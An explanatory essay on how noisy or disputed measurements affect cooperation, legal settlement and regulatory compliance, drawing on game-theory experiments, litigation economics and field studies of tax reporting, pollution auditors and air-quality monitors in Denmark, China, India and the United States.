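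More samples would only confirm the figure of 30%, which neither of them doubts. They would agree if the figure were 10% or 50%, but 30% falls in a range that one regards as normal and the other as suspicious. Acemoglu and his co-authors also show that tiny doubts about what the signals mean can leave large disagreements, depending on how much probability the observers give to big surprises. If they give very little probability to results far from what they expect, the disagreement disappears as the doubt does.

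Their result requires the parties to start with different opinions about guilt or the evidence that don't come from different information. Many economists reject this and assume that reasonable people with the same information would hold the same beliefs. The main practical objection is that parties can usually learn what a reading means from evidence outside the disputed case. The inspectors could have a factory discharge a known amount of untreated waste and count the high readings. A few such trials would settle most of their disagreement, but they can't be run where a violation is too dangerous to stage or where each new case differs from the last.

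### What people do with private and correlated signals

Kayaba and colleagues had 224 students in Tokyo play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player saw only a private signal of the partner's choice. The signal was right 90% of the time for half of the students and 70% of the time for the rest. Generous tit-for-tat was an equilibrium at both levels of accuracy because the game continued after each round with probability 29/30 and players gave up little by cooperating.

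| | 90% accurate | 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 84.5% | 59.8% |
| Cooperation after a good signal | 92.4% | 72.6% |
| Cooperation after a bad signal | 56.0% | 43.7% |
| Difference between the two (retaliation) | 36.5 points | 28.9 points |
| Retaliation in a generous tit-for-tat equilibrium | 23.5 points | 47 points |

In theory, players should retaliate more harshly when signals are worse, because cheating is then less likely to produce a bad signal. The students instead retaliated less harshly when signals were worse. A cooperative choice earned back about 155% of its cost through the partner's later behaviour with the good signal, but only about 60% with the poor one, so players with the poor signal would have earned more by always defecting. Yet the researchers classed only about 12% of them as uncooperative.

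They estimated that more than half of the players at each accuracy level chose at random whether to retaliate after a single bad signal. In the Harvard experiment, by contrast, most lenient players waited for a second or third defection. Random leniency is harder to exploit, though the Tokyo players with the poor signal still retaliated too little. The two experiments differed in payoffs, length and kind of signal, so comparing them doesn't show which feature caused the difference in behavior.

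*Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information* (Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024) partly tests Obara's idea that correlated evidence can expose a cheat. In the experiment, run at Konstanz, both players saw both signals, and each signal was wrong 20% of the time. In one treatment, the two signals were always identical if the players had made the same choice, and independent otherwise. Two different signals therefore proved that exactly one player had defected. When only one player defected, the signals still matched 32% of the time, so the defection went undetected, but players could sustain full cooperation by cooperating until the first mismatch. Without the correlation, no cooperative equilibrium of the standard kind existed.

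People cooperated 78% of the time with correlated signals and 79% without. They understood the point of the correlation, since an estimated 56% of them used strategies that watched for mismatches. But most of those strategies punished a mismatch permanently. Among players who had cooperated and then saw a bad signal about the partner alone, 33% cooperated again in the correlated treatment, compared with 79% in the other, where the signal might have been an accident. With correlated signals, a mismatch proved that the partner had defected, and because some players did defect, there were many permanent punishments.

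Bao and colleagues made the signals public to represent parties who report truthfully, so their experiment tests whether people can use truthful reports, but not whether they would make them. Their players could also chat for two minutes before each game, which may explain some of the goodwill. It may also have helped that the patience built into the game was only just below the level at which cooperation would have been an equilibrium without correlation.

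### What a neutral public source would change

If the factories paid an independent laboratory to test both outfalls and publish the results, they could cooperate at δ = 0.9 even with the weak monitor. Each would know that the other had seen the bad reading and expected a response, so the response would no longer look like fresh cheating. They could also have the flagged factory pay its neighbour, without either having to testify. In the New York experiment, people cooperated more when signals were public than when equally noisy signals were private.

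An outside appraiser could do the same for the employer and the worker. If the bonus depended on the appraiser's verdict, the employer would gain nothing by lying and would have no reason to pay a charity. *Partnership in a Dynamic Production System* reaches a similar result for two firms that produce something together. When the firms see more of the process, they can better judge who is at fault, so they perform better and may have less need to end the relationship.

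The laboratory would still raise false alarms, and the sides could still disagree about what a published figure means. The laboratory could reduce later arguments by testing known samples and publishing its error rates before anyone is accused.

The factories would also have to act on the same published figure. Mailath and Morris (2005), in *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, found that when parties see almost, but not exactly, the same evidence, agreements in which an old signal can affect conduct indefinitely generally break down, because one party can come to believe that the others are following a different phase of the agreement. Agreements that depend only on the last few signals survive. If each factory keeps testing on its own and trusts its own figures more than the laboratory's, it would be safer to base the agreement only on recent readings.

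## Why disputed measurements make settlement harder and litigation costlier

Suppose the two factories are in a country with working courts, and the downstream factory sues the upstream one for exceeding its discharge limit. The court will award 100 if it finds a violation and nothing otherwise, and a trial will cost each side 10. Settling would save them a total of 20, but many disputes like this still go to trial.

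### The room for a deal

If both sides think the claimant has a 50% chance of winning, the claimant expects 50 from the court, less 10 in costs, and will accept anything above 40. The defendant expects to lose 50 and pay 10 in costs, so it will pay anything up to 60. Any settlement between 40 and 60, the settlement range, leaves both better off than a trial. If both put the claimant's chance at 80%, the range runs from 70 to 90.

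The range vanishes when the claimant is much more confident than the defendant thinks it should be. Let P₁ be the claimant's estimate of its own chance of winning, P₂ the defendant's estimate of the same chance, V the amount at stake, C the two sides' combined trial costs and S their combined cost of settling. No deal can satisfy both if

P₁ − P₂ > (C − S)/V.

Suppose a claim is worth 100, a trial would cost each side 10, and settling costs nothing. The two sides can then find a settlement they would both accept unless the claimant's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the defendant's by more than 20 percentage points. For example, a claimant who puts its chance at 70% wants at least 60, while a defendant who puts that chance at 45% will pay at most 55.

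Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), trace this condition to work by William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould in the early 1970s. They note that the parties will certainly go to trial if there is no settlement range, but it is less obvious that they will settle if there is one. The parties still have to agree on how to divide the 20 they would save by settling.

A noisy signal need not prevent a settlement, because only the difference between the two sides' estimates matters. If the only evidence is a test no better than a coin toss, and both sides know it, they can settle for about 50. The range of settlements both would accept disappears when the signal is disputed and each side reads it in its own favour.

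### Two readings either side of a limit

Suppose the limit is 10 milligrams of ammonia per litre, and the court will find out the true level and award the claimant 100 if it was over the limit. A trial costs each side 10. Each side hires an expert whose reading has a standard error of 1 milligram per litre. The claimant's expert reads 10 and the defendant's reads 9. If each side relies on its own expert, the claimant thinks there is a 50% chance that the true level was over the limit, and the defendant thinks there is a 16% chance. The claimant wants at least 40 (50 minus trial costs) and the defendant will pay at most 26 (16 plus trial costs), so they go to trial.

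If the experts had measured 13 and 12, they would be just as far apart, but the two sides would put the claimant's chance at 99.9% and 97.7%. They could then settle for anything between about 90 and 108. These figures follow an illustration Klerman and Lee use to explain a 1984 article by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, who argued that cases near the legal line are the most likely to reach trial.

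Pooling the readings would make a settlement possible. The average of 10 and 9 is 9.5, which gives both sides an estimate of 24% and a range from 14 to 34. The experts' one-milligram disagreement doesn't prevent settlement as long as each side gives the other's expert as much weight as its own.

When the true level is exactly at the limit, the estimates end up more than 20 points apart in 32% of disputes, however precise the instruments are. More precise instruments narrow the range around the limit in which two competent experts can disagree about which side the true level falls on. If disputes are spread evenly around the limit, halving the experts' error halves the number of trials.

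### When one side knows more

*Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* (Bebchuk, 1984) showed how unequal information can also prevent a settlement, even when nobody is mistaken. Suppose the upstream factory has treatment logs that the claimant has not seen. Half of all such defendants have bad logs and an 80% chance of losing, and the other half have clean logs and a 20% chance. The claimant can make one final demand.

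A defendant with bad logs will pay up to 90, and one with clean logs will pay up to 30. If the claimant demands 30, every defendant pays. If it demands 90, the half with bad logs pay, and it takes the other half to court, where it expects to win 20 on average and spend 10 on costs. The higher demand brings in an average of 50 per case, compared with 30 for the lower one, so the claimant demands 90. It wins only 20% of the cases that go to trial, although it would have won 50% if every case had been tried.

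A claimant who could see the logs would settle with every defendant. So if private information is what prevents settlement, requiring each side to disclose its evidence should solve the problem. Disclosure helps much less when the two sides' experts have already seen each other's data and disagree about what it means.

### Believing one's own side

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and co-authors ran a series of experiments in which neither side knew anything the other did not. Pairs of students played the two sides of a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car, with $100,000 at stake. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence and knew that the other had too. They had 30 minutes to settle, with sealed offers every five minutes, and every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they failed to settle, the defendant paid $30,560, the amount a real judge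 had awarded after reading the same file.

In Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), *Creating Convergence*, students guessed the judge's award before bargaining and earned a reward for accurate guesses. The claimant's guess averaged $6,562 more than the defendant's in the 39 pairs that settled, and $41,800 more in the 10 that did not. Half of the students also had to list the weaknesses of their own case before bargaining.

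| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Legal costs per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Claimant's guess minus defendant's guess | $21,783 | $4,676 |

Quarrelsome people might both guess further apart and settle less often, so an earlier experiment varied only when students learned their role. Some learned it before reading the file, and others only after reading it and guessing the award (Autor 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, lecture slides). Pairs who knew their roles before reading settled less often. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein 1997) concludes that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively.

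The size of the effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the timing experiment in a computer laboratory and also found fewer settlements when students knew their role first, but the difference was much smaller. They consider the replication a success, though their statistical analysis moved most of the weight towards no effect.

Disputes over the meaning of a rule produce the same bias. In Spamann (2020), *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, 391 law students took randomly assigned roles in mock Supreme Court arguments about insider trading. Most had their materials for 40 minutes or less. More than half of those who argued for the government predicted it would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those who argued against it. A reminder to answer as a neutral observer made no detectable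 difference.

In Priest and Klein's model, the parties make random errors, so the claimant is sometimes more pessimistic than the defendant. Self-serving parties err in their own favour. If each side in the river dispute shifted its expert's reading by half a milligram this way, the chance of a trial at the limit would rise from 32% to about 59%.

### Which explanation fits the evidence

Private information cannot have caused the failures in the collision experiment, because there was none. Practising lawyers seem to be overconfident too. In a survey of 481 American lawyers reported by UC Irvine, 44% of cases turned out worse than the lawyer's minimum goal. *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism* (Vasserman and Yildiz, 2018) reports that lawyers in this survey with at least ten years' experience put their chance of reaching the goal at 63% on average, and 55% reached it. Lawyers who put their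 chance at 20% and lawyers who put it at 90% both succeeded about half the time. If the lawyers had differed only in what they knew, their average forecast would have matched their average success rate.

Rejected settlement offers also suggest bias, though less clearly. *More Than a Feelin'* (2015) cites a study in which 61% of plaintiffs who refused an offer and went to trial won less than the offer, by $43,100 on average. Only 24% of defendants did worse at trial than the offer they had refused, but they did worse by an average of $1,140,000. These rates alone don't prove bias, because a gamble that usually loses can still be sensible.

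Some evidence also supports the private information explanation. Klerman and Lee describe a study of American medical malpractice files in which experts judged whether the doctor had made an error. Claims went to trial 10% of the time when the experts found an error and 23% of the time when they did not. This fits Bebchuk's account if doctors usually know whether they were at fault and pay when they were. It also fits the idea that doctors have more to lose than patients have to gain, because a verdict against them damages their reputation.

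Priest and Klein's central claim, that close cases are likelier to reach trial, has held up reasonably well. Their theory is best known for predicting that claimants will win about half of the cases that reach trial if the parties forecast accurately and have equal stakes. Most studies find some other rate, but Joel Waldfogel found that claimants' success rate was very close to 50% where trials were rare and often far from it where they were common. Yun-chien Chang and a co-author found strongly suggestive support for the model in about half a million Taiwanese cases. Klerman, Lee and Liu's *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (2018) also finds that close cases are likelier to reach trial, using a newer model in which each side has some private information.

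Differing expectations only partly explain why parties fail to settle. In conventional arbitration the arbitrator may choose any figure, whereas in final-offer arbitration they must pick one side's last offer. *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1989) calculates that parties with identical expectations would have more room for a deal under conventional arbitration. If differing expectations were the only obstacle, unions and employers should therefore settle more often under conventional arbitration, but they settle much more often under final-offer arbitration.

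The largest recent study fits the theory only in part. Using 102,721 American civil cases, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, trained a model to forecast a case's outcome from the documents filed so far. They counted a case as predictable if the forecast was concentrated on one outcome. Settlement was most common among cases of intermediate predictability. The lower rate makes sense for the least predictable cases, where the parties' forecasts can differ most. The most predictable cases probably settled less because there was nothing to bargain over, since many suits in state courts are routine claims by companies against people without lawyers.

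Their figures probably undercount settlements. They show 34% of cases as settled, whereas Klerman and Lee put the American rate at around two-thirds. If a case settled privately and the file records only a dismissal, it would presumably count as a loss for the plaintiff.

Several causes probably operate at once, but the experiments matter most for disputed measurements because they show that people can read the same file and still disagree too much to settle. Publishing all the river data would solve Bebchuk's problem of private information but would not remove this kind of disagreement. If the two sides also interpret the readings differently, as the strict and lenient inspectors did, more readings may never bring them to agreement.

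### Waiting for the next test

Lawsuits often settle late. Vasserman and Yildiz cite a study of Arizona civil cases in which 70% settled within 30 days of the trial date and 13% on the day itself. Another study found an average delay of 1.7 years in malpractice insurance cases. Delay costs money, so optimistic parties who will eventually settle would do better to settle at the start.

Optimism alone doesn't explain why parties delay settlement. In the economist Muhamet Yildiz's work, bargainers who are each too optimistic about their future bargaining power agree at once if both will stay optimistic for a long time, because each knows that the other will be just as stubborn next month and that waiting only costs money. In *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz 2004), the parties expect to learn as they go, so each holds out in the belief that events will change the other's mind. If they are patient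 enough, the delay can be very long.

Vasserman and Yildiz apply this idea to lawsuits. In their model, decisive evidence may arrive at any time before the trial. Once it does, the two sides agree immediately. Until then, they wait whenever

(P₁ − P₂) × λ × V > c,

where λ is the chance that the evidence arrives in the next month and c is what another month costs them both. (The formula assumes that the two sides have equal bargaining power and equal costs.) The left-hand side is the amount by which the two sides' hopes for the evidence exceed what it can deliver, since it cannot vindicate both.

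Suppose 100 is at stake, the trial is a year away, and a laboratory has a 10% chance each month of producing a conclusive result. Each side pays 0.5 a month to keep the case open. If the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the result will favor it is 15 percentage points higher than the defendant's, waiting looks worth 0.15 × 0.1 × 100 = 1.5 a month to the two sides combined, more than the 1 it costs them.

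| Gap between the two estimates | What the parties do |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 points | Settle at once |
| 10 to 20 points | Wait for the evidence, and settle on the day of the trial if it has not come |
| More than 20 points | Wait for the evidence, and go to trial if it has not come |

If no test were coming, the pair with the 15-point gap would settle on the first day. Instead, they wait about seven months on average and spend about 7 between them. The evidence only determines who gets the 100, so together they gain nothing from the delay.

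If a faster laboratory raises the monthly chance of a result from 10% to 50%, any gap of more than 2 points is enough to make the parties wait, but they wait only about two months. For the same reason, Vasserman and Yildiz recommend scheduling discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, early in a case.

They assume that the evidence is decisive. If the laboratory's result is open to argument, both sides may wait for it, each expecting to be proved right, and still disagree when it comes. Lera and colleagues found that, after accounting for case length, forecasts did not become more certain as the file grew, and that long cases were harder to predict from the outset. Their model used only the public file, so the parties may have learned things it could not capture. But the finding suggests that much of the evidence litigants wait for does little to make the outcome clearer.

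Making the loser pay both sides' costs, as in most of England, raises the stakes of a trial. In the river case, a gap of 17 points would then be enough to cause a trial, and waiting would also look more attractive. Work that Vasserman and Yildiz cite found that malpractice suits in Florida were more likely to reach trial under this rule. But a later study compared courts that did and did not apply it and found no significant difference in the lawsuits pursued.

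### How much each side spends

So far a trial has cost a fixed 10 a side, but litigants choose how much to spend. A standard way to model this, which the economist Gordon Tullock made popular for lobbying, treats the trial as a contest. If the claimant spends x and the defendant spends y, the claimant wins with probability

xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ).

The number r measures how strongly spending affects the outcome. At r = 0, spending has no effect. A litigant that spends twice as much as its opponent wins 53% of the time if r is 0.2 and 67% of the time if r is 1.

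When both sides spend x, one more unit from either raises its chance of winning by r/(4x), which is worth rV/(4x). Each goes on spending until that extra unit brings in exactly 1, so

x = rV/4.

With 100 at stake, each side spends 5 if r is 0.2 and 25 if r is 1. At r = 1 they spend half the prize between them, yet each has the same even chance of winning as if neither had spent anything. One-sided cases cost less. If the claimant would win with probability m when both spend the same, each side spends r × m(1 − m) × V, so at r = 1 a claimant with a 90% case and its opponent spend 9 each instead of 25. Close cases are therefore the most expensive, and they are also the most likely to go to trial.

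Contestable measurement ought to raise r. If the permit says that a sealed meter at the outfall decides the matter, an extra expert can do little beyond checking that the seal is intact. If the evidence is a handful of samples and a computer model of how ammonia spreads, a well-funded side can challenge the time and place of sampling, the laboratory's storage of the samples, and each assumption in the model. Some of this spending helps the court by exposing flaws in a bad model, but much of it only offsets the other side's spending.

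Asbestos litigation gives a rough check on the contest model. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) cites a study which found that 37 cents of every dollar spent by both sides in these suits reached the plaintiffs. In the contest with r = 1, the defendant pays 75 on average (50 in awards and 25 in costs) and the claimant keeps 25 after its own costs, or 33 cents on the dollar. With r = 0.2, the claimant keeps 82 cents. The asbestos figure corresponds to an r of about 0.9.

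Asbestos diseases appear decades after exposure, which often makes it hard to prove whose product was responsible, so we would expect a high r. The lawsuit between the oil companies Pennzoil and Texaco seems to have had a lower one. Vasserman and Yildiz report that it cost several hundred million dollars and settled for $3 billion, which would put r at 0.2 or somewhat above. Two examples can't show that contestable evidence caused the difference. Asbestos claims were also numerous, and each needed its own lawyers however clear the science was.

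### Do expensive trials make settlement easier?

An awkward objection to this argument is that if contestable evidence makes trials more expensive, it should also make settlement easier, because the settlement range is as wide as the costs that settling saves. At r = 1 the two sides save 50 by settling, so they go to trial only if their estimates are more than 50 points apart. The factories whose experts read 10 and 9 would then settle, because the claimant would accept 25 and the defendant would pay 41.

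The objection is right that contestable evidence need not lead to more trials, but that does not mean litigation gets cheaper. The table covers disputes in which the true level is exactly at the limit, so each side's estimate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%.

| | r = 0.2 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial costs, both sides | 10 | 50 |
| Share of disputes tried | 41% | 13% |
| Average spending per dispute | 4 | 6 |
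| Share tried if half of the money goes before serious bargaining | 45% | 28% |
| Average spending in that case | 7 | 32 |

Even in the top half of the table, total spending rises by half while the number of trials falls by two-thirds. The bottom half is probably closer to real litigation, since the parties pay for experts' reports and document searches long before trial, and money already spent no longer gives them a reason to settle. Klerman and Lee similarly point out that when a lawyer takes a fixed third of whatever the client recovers, the client pays that third whether the case settles or goes to trial, so the fee does not widen the settlement range.

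The table also holds the experts' error fixed. Contestable evidence usually comes with larger errors and more room for each side to shade the result in its favor, and both push the estimates apart. Whether more disputes end up in court depends on whether this effect outweighs the incentive to settle that higher litigation costs create, and that will vary with the kind of evidence.

Some disputes also avoid trial because the claimant gives up. With 100 at stake, a claimant who must spend 25 on a trial cannot credibly threaten to go to trial unless its chance of winning is above 25%, compared with 5% when a trial costs it 5. For polluters, this has the same effect as a lower hit probability, and those who know it can discharge more on the days when the evidence will be weakest.

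### Giving both sides the same forecast

The best evidence that clearer information speeds settlement comes from a field experiment in Mexico City. In *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018) gave some parties with live cases in the country's largest labour court a personalised prediction of how their case would end. In the published version, they report that this nearly doubled settlement rates and shortened cases.

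The predictions worked only when the worker was present. A worker's lawyer who receives a discouraging forecast may not pass it on, or may have their own reasons to continue the case. A court that commissions a neutral test should therefore make sure the parties themselves see the result.

Warning people about self-serving bias does little to reduce it. In earlier work that Babcock and colleagues mention, students who learned about the bias expected their opponents to suffer from it but thought themselves immune. Listing the weaknesses of their own case worked much better, and a judge could easily ask both sides to do this. But real litigants, unlike students, may worry that the other side will see the list.

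### One expert instead of two

Courts can also address disputed measurements directly. English civil courts can order the parties to rely on a single joint expert. In American federal courts, a judge may appoint an expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, but the parties can still call their own experts.

Suppose a joint expert in the river case reads 9.5. If this reading replaces the two private ones, both sides put the claimant's chance at 31% and can settle for anything between 21 and 41. If each side instead averages it with its own expert's reading, the claimant puts the chance at 36% and the defendant puts it at 14%. The gap has narrowed from 34 points to 22, which is still slightly too wide for a deal.

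A joint expert should also reduce spending, because each side has less to gain from paying for a rival interpretation. Some of the dispute may shift to the choice of expert and the wording of the instructions, but these are easier to agree on before anyone has taken a sample, when neither side knows which laboratory or method will favour it. Appointing the expert early also shortens the wait for evidence.

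Using one joint expert instead of two opposing ones reduces accuracy. If the true level is 9, a single reading will wrongly come out above the limit of 10 about 16% of the time, while the average of two independent readings will do so only 8% of the time. The joint expert can take more samples, but repeating the test won't remove an error built into the laboratory's method, which an opposing expert might have spotted.

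The Mexican experiment tested forecasts rather than measurements, so it supports joint experts only by analogy. If the factories dispute what the limit means, the court can save them money by ruling on its meaning before they pay for tests.

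## What happened when direct and reliable measurement replaced weak reporting

A joint expert replaces two partisan readings with one that neither side produced. Governments have made a similar change on a much larger scale in taxation and pollution control, and economists have studied how people responded. Evidence that was harder to falsify usually gave the authorities better information. Whether compliance rose depended on how easily people could evade the new measurement and on how the authorities used it.

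### Salaries and other income in Denmark

A Danish employee can hardly hide a salary, because the employer also reports it to the tax authority. With other income, such as small-business profits, the authority may have only the taxpayer's word. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, analysed an experiment on over 40,000 taxpayers that shows how much this difference matters. The authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people from both halves.

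The auditors found almost no evasion on income that a third party had reported, and substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported. Because third parties report most Danish income, evasion was modest overall. A past audit or a letter threatening more checks led people to declare more self-reported income, but neither affected the income they declared that third parties also reported, because the chance of being caught hiding a salary was already so high.

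People with self-reported income may be more inclined to cheat than employees, so the gap in evasion doesn't by itself prove that third-party reporting reduces cheating. The letters are better evidence because the recipients were chosen at random. Audits also miss income that auditors can't trace, such as cash payments, so the true rate of evasion on self-reported income was probably higher than the measured rate.

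Kleven and colleagues also looked at the points in the tax schedule where the marginal rate jumps, which raises the gain from hiding an extra krone. Higher rates increased evasion, but the effect was small compared with that on legal tax avoidance. Employers' wage reports are reliable because employers have little to gain by lying. A firm that understates its wage bill usually loses a tax deduction, so the employee would have to compensate the firm for a false report.

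### Automatic monitors in China

City officials in China used to report local air pollution to a central government that judged them partly on the figures and suspected them of tampering. An automatic monitoring programme began replacing their reports in 2014, with cities switching on different days. *Can technology solve the principal-agent problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) made 654 separate comparisons of reported PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) just before and just after the switch. Changing the equipment should not change the actual pollution, but the reported figures rose by 35% at once and stayed up. If the automatic readings are right, the old reports had left out about a quarter of the pollution.

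A new instrument might read higher than an old one even if nobody had cheated. However, the working-paper version by Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities, which tampering explains more easily than a difference between instruments does. Under-reporting was also greater in cities with dirtier air, where officials had more to hide.

Online searches for face masks and air filters, which strongly predict purchases according to Greenstone and colleagues, also rose after automation. Residents had apparently been buying too little protection because they believed the old figures. These results concern what officials reported and what residents knew, so they don't show that the air became cleaner.

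They do show that judging a new monitor by the record it produces can be misleading. A city whose reported pollution rose by 35% looked much worse, although its air had not changed. An official in Beijing who compared the figures from before and after the new monitoring began would have concluded that the programme had failed.

### Auditors who worked for the plants

Where measurement can't be automated, a person has to take the sample. The Indian state of Gujarat requires plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who measures their emissions in three seasons. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The penalties were severe on paper, since the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports. But control plants in the experiment described below paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking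 all the samples, so some auditors probably never took them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state regulator. Their experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. For a random half of the plants, the researchers made four changes:

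- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The researchers also sent the engineers to some plants that had kept the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. For airborne particulates, the auditors reported 7% of these plants over the limit, while the engineers found 59% over it. The auditors put 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean, compared with 19% in the engineers' measurements.

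The table pools all pollutants. The last row gives the highest hit probability consistent with the other two rows, because it is calculated as if auditors never put a compliant reading over the limit.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the engineers | 44% | 39% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 16% | 33% |
| Highest possible hit probability | 35% | 86% |

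Some of the remaining difference comes from real changes in a plant's emissions in the days between two visits. But the reform didn't end false reporting. 39% of the auditors' particulate readings still fell in the narrow band under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

The most informative comparison is among the 15 audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time in the second year. These firms reported higher pollution at the plants where they worked under the new rules. The reform therefore did more than attract honest auditors. Extra income alone can't explain the change either, since a firm had that income wherever it was working.

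Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that none would have done much alone. Auditors who earned more but faced no checks could keep the extra money, and auditors who faced checks but still depended on the plants for work would gain from a reputation for leniency. There is some weaker evidence about the accuracy bonus alone, because reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just when the bonus began. But no comparison group had the other changes without the bonus.

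### What the plants did

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at all the plants themselves. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the other group, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The audit reports had shown pollution about 0.10 standard deviations higher in the reformed group. As in China, reported conditions got worse when actual conditions did not.

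But the share of readings within the limit rose by under 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest fifth of the distribution, and Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator rarely doing much about small violations. A plant up to one and a half times over the limit received a closure warning or lost its electricity in less than 10% of cases, while a plant more than ten times over did so in more than 70%.

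Better evidence deters most where the penalty is large. If the hit probabilities in the table held at every level of pollution and the regulator treated audits like its own inspections, the chance of a severe sanction for a plant slightly over the limit would rise from at most 3.5% to at most 9%. For a plant more than ten times over, it would rise from about 25% to about 60%. The plant slightly over the limit would still have little reason to spend money on treatment.

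The estimate of 0.21 is imprecise and depends partly on a few very dirty plants. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowered it to 0.11. The researchers argue that those readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations. They also warn that two years is a short time and that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300 per plant, against costs of $1,300.

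### Clean air one day in six

In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) designates counties that exceed national air-quality limits as "nonattainment" areas, which brings stricter rules for factories and can block highway funding. Many of the monitors that measure fine particles run only one day in six, and the EPA publishes the dates a year ahead. Running a monitor on this schedule cost about $21,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for daily operation, which saved about $12 million a year across some 600 sites. By comparison, *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) cites an estimate that nonattainment costs manufacturers about $20 billion in revenue a year.

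Satellites pass over every day, including days when the monitor on the ground is off. Zou used 13 years of satellite data for 1,193 sites and found 1.6% more particle pollution on unmonitored days than on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7% in places where the previous month's pollution had been over the annual limit, and disappeared where recent air quality had been good.

Several checks tie the gap to the monitoring schedule. Zou found no gap at sites that monitored every day, or at sites that followed the same six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. The gap also disappeared when a one-in-six-day monitor closed permanently. This is strong evidence because almost nothing else in nature or industry follows a six-day cycle.

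A 7% gap between monitored and unmonitored days can be enough for a city over the limit to pass. Suppose the limit is an annual average of 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, and a city averages 16 on unmonitored days. If the city could keep pollution 7% lower on monitored days all year, its monitor would record an average just under 15 and it would pass, though its true average would be 15.8.

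After the monitors closed, pollution rose on what had been the monitored days and hardly changed on the others. So polluters had been cutting emissions on monitored days, not moving them to other days, and the monitors had recorded unusually low pollution. The announced schedule deterred pollution on one day in six and left the other five almost as they would have been with no monitor.

Hundreds of factories are unlikely to have arranged this among themselves, because the EPA judges the whole county and each factory's contribution is small. Local governments had more reason to act, and Zou found that one way they did so was by issuing more public warnings on monitored days. These warnings ask people to drive less and save energy when the governments expect bad air. They were about 10% more likely on monitored days than on other days, and about 100 of the 6,232 warnings seem to have fallen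 on monitored days because those days were monitored.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) repeated the exercise with data from 2014 to 2020. On days without readings, pollution was on average 9% higher near monitors that ran one day in three and 4% higher near monitors that were supposed to run daily. Its analysis of the one-in-six-day sites was inconclusive. Zou found almost no gap at the one-in-three-day sites and suggested that doubling the frequency from one day in six to one day in three might solve most of the problem. The newer figures make that change look less promising, but the two studies cover different years and use different estimates of pollution, so it is hard to say which is the better guide.

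The inspectors also screened 423 intermittent sites individually. The air was worse when the site was offline at 36% of them, and better at some others. The inspectors stress that these results don't prove malicious behaviour at any particular site. Adjusting for the difference would have moved 18% of the sites with worse offline air from meeting the limit to exceeding it.

The EPA agreed to screen sites regularly with alternative measurements and to stop sharing the schedule widely. Restricting the schedule will do less than it appears to, because the dates still go to state and local agencies, and Zou's evidence about warnings points to local governments. Anyone who watched a monitor for a few weeks could also work out a fixed cycle. Secret or random dates would be better, but the agency that runs the monitor has to know when to switch it on. Continuous monitors avoid this problem.

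Even a continuous monitor can help a polluter if the polluter sees its readings. The Inspector General describes a company in Texas that received a monitor's readings from the state every five minutes and allegedly altered its emissions when the readings rose. Oklahoma had given the same company similar access but withdrew it after a complaint.

### Missing readings and friendly contractors

A monitor meant to run every day may still miss the most polluted days if somebody turns it off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether American monitors went offline when local governments forecast bad air. They began with a Jersey City monitor that officials were suspected of shutting down during a 2013 traffic jam. It collected 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters that behaved similarly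 in 14 metropolitan areas.

EPA staff made a similar check in 2022, and the EPA Office of Inspector General reports the results. At 79 of 1,343 fine-particle monitoring sites, or about 6%, readings were missing more often on high-pollution days. A test with a 5% false alarm probability would flag roughly 67 of the 1,343 sites even if no operator were cheating. Equipment may also fail more often in heavy smoke or heat. A list like this is a good guide to which sites to inspect, but it would be weak evidence in an accusation.

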